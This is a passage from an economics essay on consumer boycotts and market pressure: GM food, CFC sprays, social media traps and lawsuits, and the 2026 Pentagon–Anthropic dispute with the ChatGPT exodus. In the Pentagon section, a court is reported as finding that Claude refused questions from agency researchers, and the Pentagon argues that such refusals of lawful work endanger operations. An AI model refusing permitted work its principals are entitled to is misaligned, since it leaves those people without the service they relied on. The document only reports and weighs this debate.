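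British shoppers could refuse modified food for as long as they liked, because a shopper who avoids modified soya loses nothing when her neighbour eats it. American shoppers could have refused too, but federal law did not require labels on modified food until 2022, and few seem to have minded. The American company Calgene began selling a fresh modified tomato in 1994, and demand stayed high. The tomato failed because it cost too much to grow and distribute.

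### Whether the food was dangerous

A committee of 20 scientists reviewed almost 900 studies for the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). It found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones. It also compared health data from North America, where people had eaten modified food for two decades, with data from Europe, where they mostly hadn't. The committee rejected claims linking the food to cancer and other illnesses, according to Agri-Pulse's *NAS study backs safety of GMO foods* (2016).

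The committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect, and its finding covers only the crops it examined. It was more worried about farming. *GMO foods pose greater risk to agriculture than human health, experts say* (Bonessi, 2016) describes resistance to herbicides and pesticides as the major problem the committee identified.

British shoppers did not have this evidence in 1999. But modified soya offered them no benefit they could notice, so even a slight suspicion that it was dangerous was reason enough to avoid it. The chairman of the House of Commons science committee made much the same point in Hansard's *Gmos And Biotechnology* (2000), saying that some people claimed mobile phones were risky too, but nobody complained about them because they were so useful. The tomato paste did offer shoppers a benefit, but it was worth less than 6p a tin.

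Some people also had objections that health studies could not resolve. In the same debate, an MP said she had no confidence in companies that had put modified food on the market without public consent or labels. Others worried about wildlife. Both are reasonable grounds for wanting a choice, even when the food is safe to eat.

Supermarkets responded to what their customers believed, though, and would have done so whether or not it was true. The European Union's scientific advisers judged Zeneca's tomato safe in October 1999, according to Reuters (1999), but by then shops no longer sold the paste. Cox (2000) reported that the company, by then part of AstraZeneca, was spending $60 million a year on modified crops and earning nothing from them. Tobacco companies had also given customers what they wanted when smokers made the opposite mistake and trusted filters.

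### Aerosol sprays and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had worked on leaded petrol at General Motors, led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs do not burn, are not very poisonous and react with almost nothing, so they were much safer in a kitchen than the gases in earlier refrigerators. After the Second World War, manufacturers also used them to push hairspray and deodorant out of cans. By 1974 about half of the CFCs used worldwide went into sprays.

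That June, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory in *Nature* about what happened to these gases next. Because CFCs react with so little, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its three oxygen atoms. It then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

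In November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC sprays. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reports a Harvard scientist's prediction that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate. The Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected the petition in July 1975 for lack of evidence. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory but advised the government to wait before regulating.

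Some companies did not wait. NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* records that Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American aerosol manufacturer, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. The company, now SC Johnson, says in *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* that its chief executive, Sam Johnson, went ahead although another executive wanted to wait for a longer study. This is the company's flattering account of itself, and Johnson may have seen a commercial advantage as well as a duty. The change was not especially difficult, because other manufacturers already used hydrocarbons such as butane, which were cheap but flammable.

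Fluorocarbon emissions from aerosol sprays fell roughly 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978). The federal government ordered an end to most fluorocarbon sprays in March 1978, and the phase-out began that October. The EPA said consumers might not notice, because many manufacturers had already switched to other gases or mechanical pumps.

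These figures measure propellant rather than cans sold, so they reflect both shoppers giving up sprays and manufacturers changing the gas. Regulation also contributed. Oregon banned CFC sprays in 1975, and from October 1976 every manufacturer knew that a federal ban was likely. But Johnson Wax changed its products before either the Academy's report or the federal proposal, when the main pressure came from the public.

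One household's hairspray, like one driver's leaded petrol, makes no measurable difference, so purely selfish customers would have kept spraying. Many Americans evidently cared about a harm that fell on everybody, but they gave up very little by switching, since a roll-on deodorant works about as well. Drivers who bought unleaded petrol instead of misfuelling, by contrast, had to pay more.

### Why people kept their refrigerators

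The same Americans kept buying refrigerators, which also contained CFCs. A family without a refrigerator would have had to shop every day and throw away spoiled food. Manufacturers also used CFCs to blow bubbles into foam and to clean electronic circuit boards. Someone choosing a sofa or a radio could not tell whether its manufacturer had used CFCs.

Chemical companies also expected substitute refrigerants to cost several times as much as CFCs, and refrigerator manufacturers would have had to redesign their compressors. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. World production of CFCs had fallen after 1974, but by 1986 it was rising again as other uses grew.

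In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, and PCT's *Timeline modern aerosol technology* notes that each agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments ended nearly all production in those countries by 1996. As the supply shrank, CFCs became more expensive and substitutes had a guaranteed market. A refrigerator manufacturer could change its refrigerant without worrying that a competitor would keep the old one and undercut it. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so manufacturers gained little by moving there.

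### What made refusal possible

Both groups of shoppers had cheap substitutes. Unmodified soya tasted the same, and a pump or a different gas worked well enough for hairspray. Customers achieved much less where the substitutes cost noticeably more, as with unmodified animal feed and new refrigerants, even though a pound of CFCs from a scrapped refrigerator does about as much damage as a pound from a spray can.

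Shoppers could also identify the products they were refusing. A spray can is easy to recognise, and manufacturers that had changed propellant could advertise the change. In 1976 US agencies proposed compulsory labels for products containing fluorocarbons, according to Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays*. British food labels gave shoppers similar information, but not about meat from animals fed modified crops. Labels can also outlast their purpose. Waste360's *Despite CFCs Being Banned for Decades from Consumer Products* reports that "CFC free" is still common on American products, long after the law made it true of every consumer spray.

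Campaigners had only a few large companies to persuade. Tesco, Sainsbury's and Asda together had about 60% of the British grocery market in December 2000, according to GMWatch's *Tesco and Asda act to phase out meat and dairy products*, so a decision by three boards could change what most of the country ate. The chains sold similar food, often in the same towns, and each feared looking worse than the others. But having few companies to persuade was not enough by itself. A few large companies also produced most of the world's CFCs, and they kept selling them for refrigerators until governments intervened.

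## Social media users who would rather the product did not exist

Unlike a British shopper avoiding modified soya, a student who gives up Instagram while her friends keep using it misses the jokes, photographs and party invitations they share there. She may keep using it for that reason alone, even if she wishes nobody had invented it. She is also a user rather than a customer, because advertisers pay for the app.

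### How a product can trap its users

Many products become more useful as more people use them. This network effect usually benefits everyone who joins, but a popular product can also make life worse for people who don't use it. A student misses only a few jokes if ten of her hundred classmates join a new app, but she may not hear about parties if ninety do. Once being left out bothers her more than the app does, she joins too, and she is still worse off than before the app existed.

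*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "product market trap" for a situation in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody used it. Economists usually value a free app by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. That payment includes the cost of being left out, which the app created.

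### What students would accept to quit

To separate the two, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment with American college students in the summer of 2023 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, followed by 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users. The users put a price on quitting for four weeks in three situations: quitting alone, quitting when other students at their university had also been offered money to quit, and quitting together with all the participating students.

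The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a student selected to quit would be paid that amount if it was at least her price. Naming too high a price could make her miss a deal she wanted, and it would not raise the payment. In the third situation, she chose between everyone quitting and everyone staying. If she wanted everyone to quit, the researchers added money to the option of everyone staying to see how much she would give up to have everyone quit.

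| Current users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit when others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would give up for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would give up money for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

About nine in ten users would have had to be paid to quit alone, yet on average users would have paid for everyone to quit. Non-users would have paid more, an average of $65 to stop other students using TikTok and $39 to stop them using Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

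Users differed widely in their views. More than half of the Instagram users wanted everyone to stay, so the average is negative because the rest felt strongly. The last two rows of the table show that far more TikTok users favoured a month's break at their university than a world without the app, while more Instagram users favoured a world without the app than a break. The number of users who count as trapped therefore depends on which question is used.

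### One student's decision

A TikTok user with average preferences is $24 worse off if everyone at her university, including her, uses TikTok for a month than if nobody does. If she alone quits, she loses another $55, leaving her $79 worse off in total, so she keeps using it.

The user would want $55 a month to quit TikTok alone, but she would pay $24 to have it gone for others as well as herself. Her continued use shows only that she prefers staying to leaving by herself. An economist who asked only about quitting alone would mistake the $55 for TikTok's benefit to her. While she stays, TikTok can sell her attention to advertisers.

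An agreement among the students to quit might not last, either. Even if the others had been asked to quit, the average TikTok user would still have wanted to be paid $39 to quit too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few with access, or may want the app for news from outside the university. Each student would then be tempted to return, just as Ann and Ben each wanted the heavier car whatever the other did.

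Among users who wished the app did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. A company can take advantage of this fear. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a firm can increase demand by making things worse for people who don't use its product, without improving the product. For example, TikTok hides video comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads from them.

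### How far the experiment can be trusted

The students who took part may have disliked social media more than other students did. Only 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Among those who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who accepted. The 39% is still a large minority, but the gap suggests that the headline figures are too high for students in general. The results may also not apply to the wider population, since about 72% of the users in the samples were women and older people may worry less about missing out.

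The question about everyone quitting was also more hypothetical than the researchers had intended. They told students that a mass deactivation would go ahead if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. They fell far short, as the company that supplied the sample had signed up only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges involved. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions, which made the event sound likely, bordered on deception. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of a mass deactivation at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no keener on keeping the app. But nobody found out what a campus without Instagram would feel like, or whether students would want it back after the four weeks.

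To check whether students just disliked technology companies, or other people staring at their phones, the researchers asked a third group about map apps, which shouldn't make non-users feel left out. These students wanted to keep the apps, and only 5% preferred a world without them. They valued the apps less when asked about everyone quitting, so a general dislike of technology may explain part of the social media result, but probably not most of it.

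Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups of people to take breaks from social media together. The experiment is good evidence that many students feel trapped, but it does not show what share of all users do.

### Use that people wish they could limit

People may also use an app more than they want to because they find it hard to stop. This would be a problem even if none of their friends used it. In the student experiment, a third of the TikTok users who wished the app did not exist mentioned addiction as a reason for staying.

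*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which would be about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on these apps. People would presumably choose the other 69% even with perfect self-control, although some of it may come from the fear of missing out.

The estimate comes from a randomised experiment in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. The researchers paid some participants to use six kinds of app less for about three weeks. These participants cut their use by 39% while they were paid and kept using the apps less afterwards, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a tool, but these participants cut their use by about 16% without being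 paid.

This evidence is stronger than survey answers because the researchers measured what people did on their phones. But they calculated the 31% from a model of habit and temptation, and a different model could give a different answer. Some participants may have set limits because the tool was new or because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The participants had volunteered to have their phones tracked, in the first year of the pandemic, when many people were stuck at home. The study included no children, who may have less self-control.

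A tool that limits screen time could help someone who scrolls for longer than she planned, but it doesn't help a student who would be left out if she logged off. The company doesn't lose money when either user is unhappy, as long as she keeps looking at advertisements.

### The advertisers' boycott of July 2020

Advertisers supplied about 98% of Facebook's revenue in 2020, so they were the customers who could withhold money. That June, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP asked companies not to advertise on Facebook in July. They wanted Facebook to do more about hate speech and misinformation. More than 1,000 advertisers joined the campaign, Stop Hate for Profit.

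On 26 June Unilever said it would stop advertising on Facebook in the US for the rest of the year, and Facebook's shares fell by about 8%. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would ban advertisements describing people of a particular race, religion or immigration status as a threat to others. It would also label posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy. In October Facebook banned Holocaust denial.

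Facebook's revenue kept growing during the boycott. Advertising revenue rose 10% from a year earlier in the second quarter, and at about the same rate in the first three weeks of July. Total revenue in the third quarter was $21.5 billion, up 22%. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to show in these totals.

Facebook had over nine million advertisers, most of them small businesses, and the 100 largest supplied only 16% of its revenue. If all 100 had left for a month, the company would have lost about 1.3% of a year's revenue. The actual loss would have been smaller, because Facebook auctions its advertising space and other advertisers would have bought most of it at a somewhat lower price. Many small businesses could not easily join the boycott, since they relied on Facebook to find customers, especially during the pandemic.

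The boycott probably influenced the new policies, given the timing of the June announcement. But Facebook was already under pressure from its own employees, politicians and a civil rights audit. Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that a threat to a small part of the company's revenue would not make it change its policies, and the campaign's organisers said in July that Facebook had not met most of their demands.

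Advertisers also had their own reasons for choosing this issue. A company doesn't want its name next to a racist post, because readers may think less of its brand. It has no similar reason to object when a teenager stays up past midnight scrolling, since she sees more of its ads.

### What juries did that users had not

Thousands of families, school districts and governments have sued social media companies over harm to young people. US law generally protects the companies from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers focused on the design of the apps, citing endless feeds, videos that play automatically and notifications that prompt users to return.

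The first case to reach a jury involved a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley, who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had hooked her as a child and contributed to anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed her troubled home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*.

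On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently, knew the designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30% (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The damages came to $6 million, a trivial sum for either company, and share prices barely moved (Geo News, *US jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The verdict concerned one woman and does not settle how much social media harms young people in general.

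State governments have won much larger sums. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million (FOX 11, *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*, 2026). The state had accused Meta of misleading users about safety and enabling the sexual exploitation of children. On 26 August Meta settled with state attorneys general for $17.1 billion (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, 2026), about a month of its 2025 revenue. The deal ended a federal trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

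The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that nearly every state and territory joined the settlement, which is worth up to $18 billion, and that Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. It also reports that in October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty in a separate case. A jury had found that the company misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, the boycotters' main complaint in 2020. Meta said it would appeal.

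A second Los Angeles trial, involving two teenagers, ended without a verdict. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, Meta settled around the start of jury selection, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled in early November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Such settlements compensate the plaintiffs, but they also keep executives from testifying and leave open whether a jury would have found the companies liable.

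School districts have had less success. They are bystanders that say they bear some of the cost of their pupils' poor mental health. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four districts (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health* (UA.News) reports that a federal case brought by other districts was still under way in early November.

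### Rules that apply to a whole class at once

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on social media. Geo News reports that at least 20 states enacted laws on children and social media in 2025, including some on phones in schools, and that a trade association backed by Meta and Google is challenging age checks in court. By early 2026, 34 states and the District of Columbia restricted or banned phones in schools, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. Australia has gone further by barring children under 16 from having social media accounts.

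A 14-year-old whose parents take away her Instagram account misses the conversations her classmates still have there. She would miss less if these rules kept her whole class off the app, which her parents cannot do alone. She may still want to get around the rules, as the students' answers suggest, so a ban needs enforcement as well as popular support. A ban also takes the apps away from children who benefit from them, including some who find friends online that they cannot find at school.

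## The Pentagon contract of 2026 and the users who left ChatGPT

Someone who quits ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can switch to a competitor's the same day and lose very little, because, unlike a student who quits Instagram, she doesn't need to use the same service as her friends. In early 2026 many Americans switched in protest at OpenAI's contract with the US military. Meanwhile the military, a far larger customer, was punishing OpenAI's rival Anthropic for insisting on limits that the protesters wanted.

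### Two limits that Anthropic kept

The campaign to leave ChatGPT began before the military contract. In late January 2026, activists started QuitGPT, which asked people to cancel their subscriptions. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political fund supporting President Trump, and that US immigration authorities were screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

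Anthropic was then negotiating with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The armed forces already used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for classified work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that they used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

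The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused two: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current AI models were not reliable enough to run weapons unsupervised, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do with personal data the government can legally buy. Both positions are reasonable. The people with the most to lose, those the government might watch or attack by mistake, had no part in the contract.

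Amodei turned down the Pentagon's final demand on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he would declare the company a "supply chain risk". He formally did so on 3 March, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic lost its contract, and other military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

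An ordinary customer can withdraw only its own money, but the Pentagon could also tell its suppliers what not to buy. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though Adevărul points out that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has established the amount. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the damage came from the label, since the contract itself was worth at most $200 million.

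### OpenAI's deal and the weekend that followed

Late on Friday 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics pointed out that it also allowed all lawful uses, so the prohibitions might add little to existing law.

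Many ChatGPT users responded by deleting the app. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. US users deleted ChatGPT 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and a further 51% on the Saturday, when Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

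The 295% figure compares one day's deletions with the previous day's, and Lee does not give the number of deletions on either day, so a small share of users could have produced it. If, to invent an example, one US user in 1,000 deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 would have deleted it on the Saturday. Deletions averaged three times their usual rate from Saturday to Tuesday, so 12 users in 1,000 would have deleted the app over those four days instead of the usual four. The extra eight are under 1% of US users. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people who deleted it probably kept using the website.

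Other figures in Lee's post are consistent with a small loss of users. Daily US users of the ChatGPT app fell 13% on the Saturday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the Monday. US visits to the website were down 17% on the Sunday, but Lee seems to be comparing that Sunday with the Monday before, and people may use ChatGPT less at weekends.

QuitGPT claimed in early March that more than a million people had joined it. Nobody outside the campaign has verified its count, which included people who had only pledged to leave or shared its message. OpenAI had over 900 million weekly users by then, so a million people would be about one in 900. Their leaving would matter more if they had all been paying. *La era de la IA barata llegó a su fin*, an opinion essay in la diaria, puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at 35 million in early 2026. A million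 of those would be about 3%, well below the hypothetical AI company's break-even point of 10%.

Users switching from ChatGPT to Claude changed Claude's numbers much more than ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users. If one ChatGPT user in 300 had started using Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by a fifth. But Claude was already growing for other reasons. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, before Anthropic's final refusal. Downloads of Google's Gemini chatbot also rose in the US, by 9% over the two days, although Google had taken no part in the argument.

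### What OpenAI changed

On 2 March Altman announced amendments to the contract. Under the new wording, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans at home, including by analysing personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman conceded that OpenAI should not have rushed the deal and that it had looked opportunistic.

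The public reaction seems to have mattered, since OpenAI changed a signed agreement with its most powerful customer within three days, and it is hard to think why it would have done so if nobody had complained. It is much less clear that lost subscriptions were the reason. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and lawyers and journalists were publicly criticizing the contract's wording. OpenAI may have worried more about losing researchers than subscribers, most of whom had stayed. Similarly, Facebook changed some of its rules in the summer of 2020 during a boycott that hardly affected its revenue.

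OpenAI also kept the contract. The amendments dealt mainly with surveillance and left the limits on autonomous weapons tied to existing law and Pentagon policy. Subscribers cannot tell whether anyone observes the amendments, because the Pentagon uses the models on classified networks. Someone who returned to ChatGPT because of the new wording was buying a credence good, much like a smoker who chose a brand by its tar reading, although somebody had at least measured the tar.

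The protesters resembled the Americans who gave up aerosol sprays in the 1970s. Most of them had little to fear personally from military AI but acted anyway, and doing so required very little sacrifice. Anthropic had recently made switching easier by letting people import what another chatbot had remembered about them, which was one of the few things a long-standing ChatGPT user would otherwise have lost by leaving.

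### The customer that wanted fewer limits

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against the Pentagon on one of them. Freedom Bunker reports that she found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it had wanted to make a public example of the company.

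On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Steptoe, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that the law, like the one in the San Francisco case, applied only to suppliers with malicious intent.

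Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

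From the Pentagon's point of view, a model that refuses a lawful order is a defective product. Like other dissatisfied customers, the Pentagon complained, and when that failed it took its business elsewhere. This was ordinary market discipline, but it penalized Anthropic for keeping a safeguard. Airlines had similarly pressed Boeing to spare their pilots simulator training on the 737 MAX, and Boeing, unlike Anthropic, agreed.

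Anthropic could perhaps afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from other buyers. It also kept investors' confidence. Adevărul reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and that its shares rose 17% on the first day. They fell back towards the offer price the following morning, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors thought of the dispute, since they had many other things to consider.

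Even the Pentagon could not stop using Claude at once. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. In May Michael described Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, as a separate national security matter that the whole government was handling. By November he said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described were much broader than the two that had ended the talks.

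### Whether the shift lasted

Claude kept growing for months after the protest. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the economists Nikhil Datta, Peter John Lambert and Patrick Schneider used anonymous bank and card records to study who pays for AI. The University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026) reports their finding that Claude's share of what consumers paid directly to AI companies rose from 7% to 29% between December 2025 and July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 53%.

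Little of this seems to have been about the Pentagon. Datta and his colleagues date Claude's gain to the period after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and to the spread of Claude Code, its programming tool. Infobae reports that about a quarter of the gain came from subscribers moving to more expensive plans, which people do because they want to use a product more. In July, 6.2% of Claude's subscribers were paying over £80 a month, compared with 0.3% of ChatGPT's. About a fifth of Claude's new subscribers had been paying for ChatGPT and had cancelled. Some of them may have left in protest, but the other four-fifths had not cancelled a ChatGPT subscription.

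ChatGPT's income from British subscribers may have risen even though its share of their spending fell. The number of British subscribers has been doubling roughly every year. If spending grew at the same rate, it rose by about half over those seven months, so for every £100 that people spent in December, they spent £150 in July. ChatGPT's part would have gone from £74 to about £80.

In the bank records for July, ChatGPT had 71.2% of active subscribers to AI assistants and Claude had 27.1%. ChatGPT was also well ahead in spending. These figures conflict with *Anthropic subscriptions overtake OpenAI in the UK, fresh data suggests* (Hunt, 2026), which reported in August that Anthropic had passed OpenAI.

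British data may miss some of the protest. People in Britain had less reason to be angry about surveillance of Americans, and the market shares leave out subscriptions bought through app stores, where Sensor Tower saw the reaction. But American card records do not show a collapse. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April, two months after OpenAI's deal, 2.4% of US consumers were paying for an OpenAI product and 0.5% for an Anthropic one. The share paying for Anthropic had grown in recent months. No study has separated people who left ChatGPT over the contract from people who tried Claude because of the publicity or preferred it.

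### What makes subscribers switch

Egan and colleagues had data on 174 million American consumers and 114 billion card payments between January 2021 and April 2026. By the end of that period, only 2.9% of consumers paid for AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, the four companies studied. Nearly all of them paid $30 a month or less. Consumers under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older ones.

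Depending on the company, only 20% to 45% of customers were still paying a year after subscribing, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose around the release of major new models. The British study similarly found that sign-ups rose by 39.5% when Anthropic released something important, compared with 10% in a period chosen at random. Paying customers do respond to what AI companies do, but they have responded mostly to better models.

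PNC, an American bank, seems to disagree about how loyal subscribers are. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports the bank's finding that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average. About 2% of households had one. But seven months is short enough that subscriptions could still be easy to leave. If the same proportion of subscribers leaves every month, a company that keeps 20% of them for a year loses about 13% a month, and its average subscription lasts eight months. One that keeps 45% loses about 6% a month, and its average subscription lasts nearly 16. PNC's figure is close to the bottom of this range, though it may be too low, since many subscriptions are too new to have lasted longer.

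Customers' threat to leave is weaker when they subscribe only briefly. Suppose an AI company makes $10 a month from a subscriber. If she would have stayed forever, as Klein and Leffler assumed, her subscription is worth $2,400 today at 5% interest. If she would have left after eight months anyway, it is worth about $80, so a scandal that drives her away costs the company a thirtieth as much.

On the other hand, a company that loses more than half of its subscribers each year has to keep finding new ones. A bad reputation could put off people who have not signed up yet, and their absence would not appear in any count of cancellations. It would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, because consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 and only about 20% of Anthropic's. (Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which choose their suppliers differently.)

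Free users have less influence than subscribers. ChatGPT had at least 20 free users for every subscriber in early 2026, if la diaria's figures are right. When a free user leaves in protest, OpenAI immediately saves the cost of serving her and loses only the chance that she would later have paid or looked at advertisements.

### What it would cost to give up chatbots altogether

Someone who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in March changed suppliers but kept using AI. Giving up AI altogether is a much larger sacrifice for some people. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large. In March 2026 the researchers asked 1,908 American AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount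 to estimate how much the average user would want.

Users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month, up from $98 the previous July. The median was only $11.40, so half of users would have accepted about that much or less. A minority who wanted far more raised the average, and 12% of those surveyed refused even $500. Frequent users wanted the most. The median was rising fast, from about 50 cents in a small survey in December 2024 to $2.27 or $3.39 in July 2025 (the paper gives both figures).

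Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, so some may have named a price carelessly. The sample also seems keener on AI than most people. A quarter said they had a paid subscription. The researchers use an estimate that 56% of American adults use AI. If a quarter of those adults had a paid subscription, that would be about 14% of all adults, nearly five times the share Egan and colleagues found in card records. Employer-paid subscriptions account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

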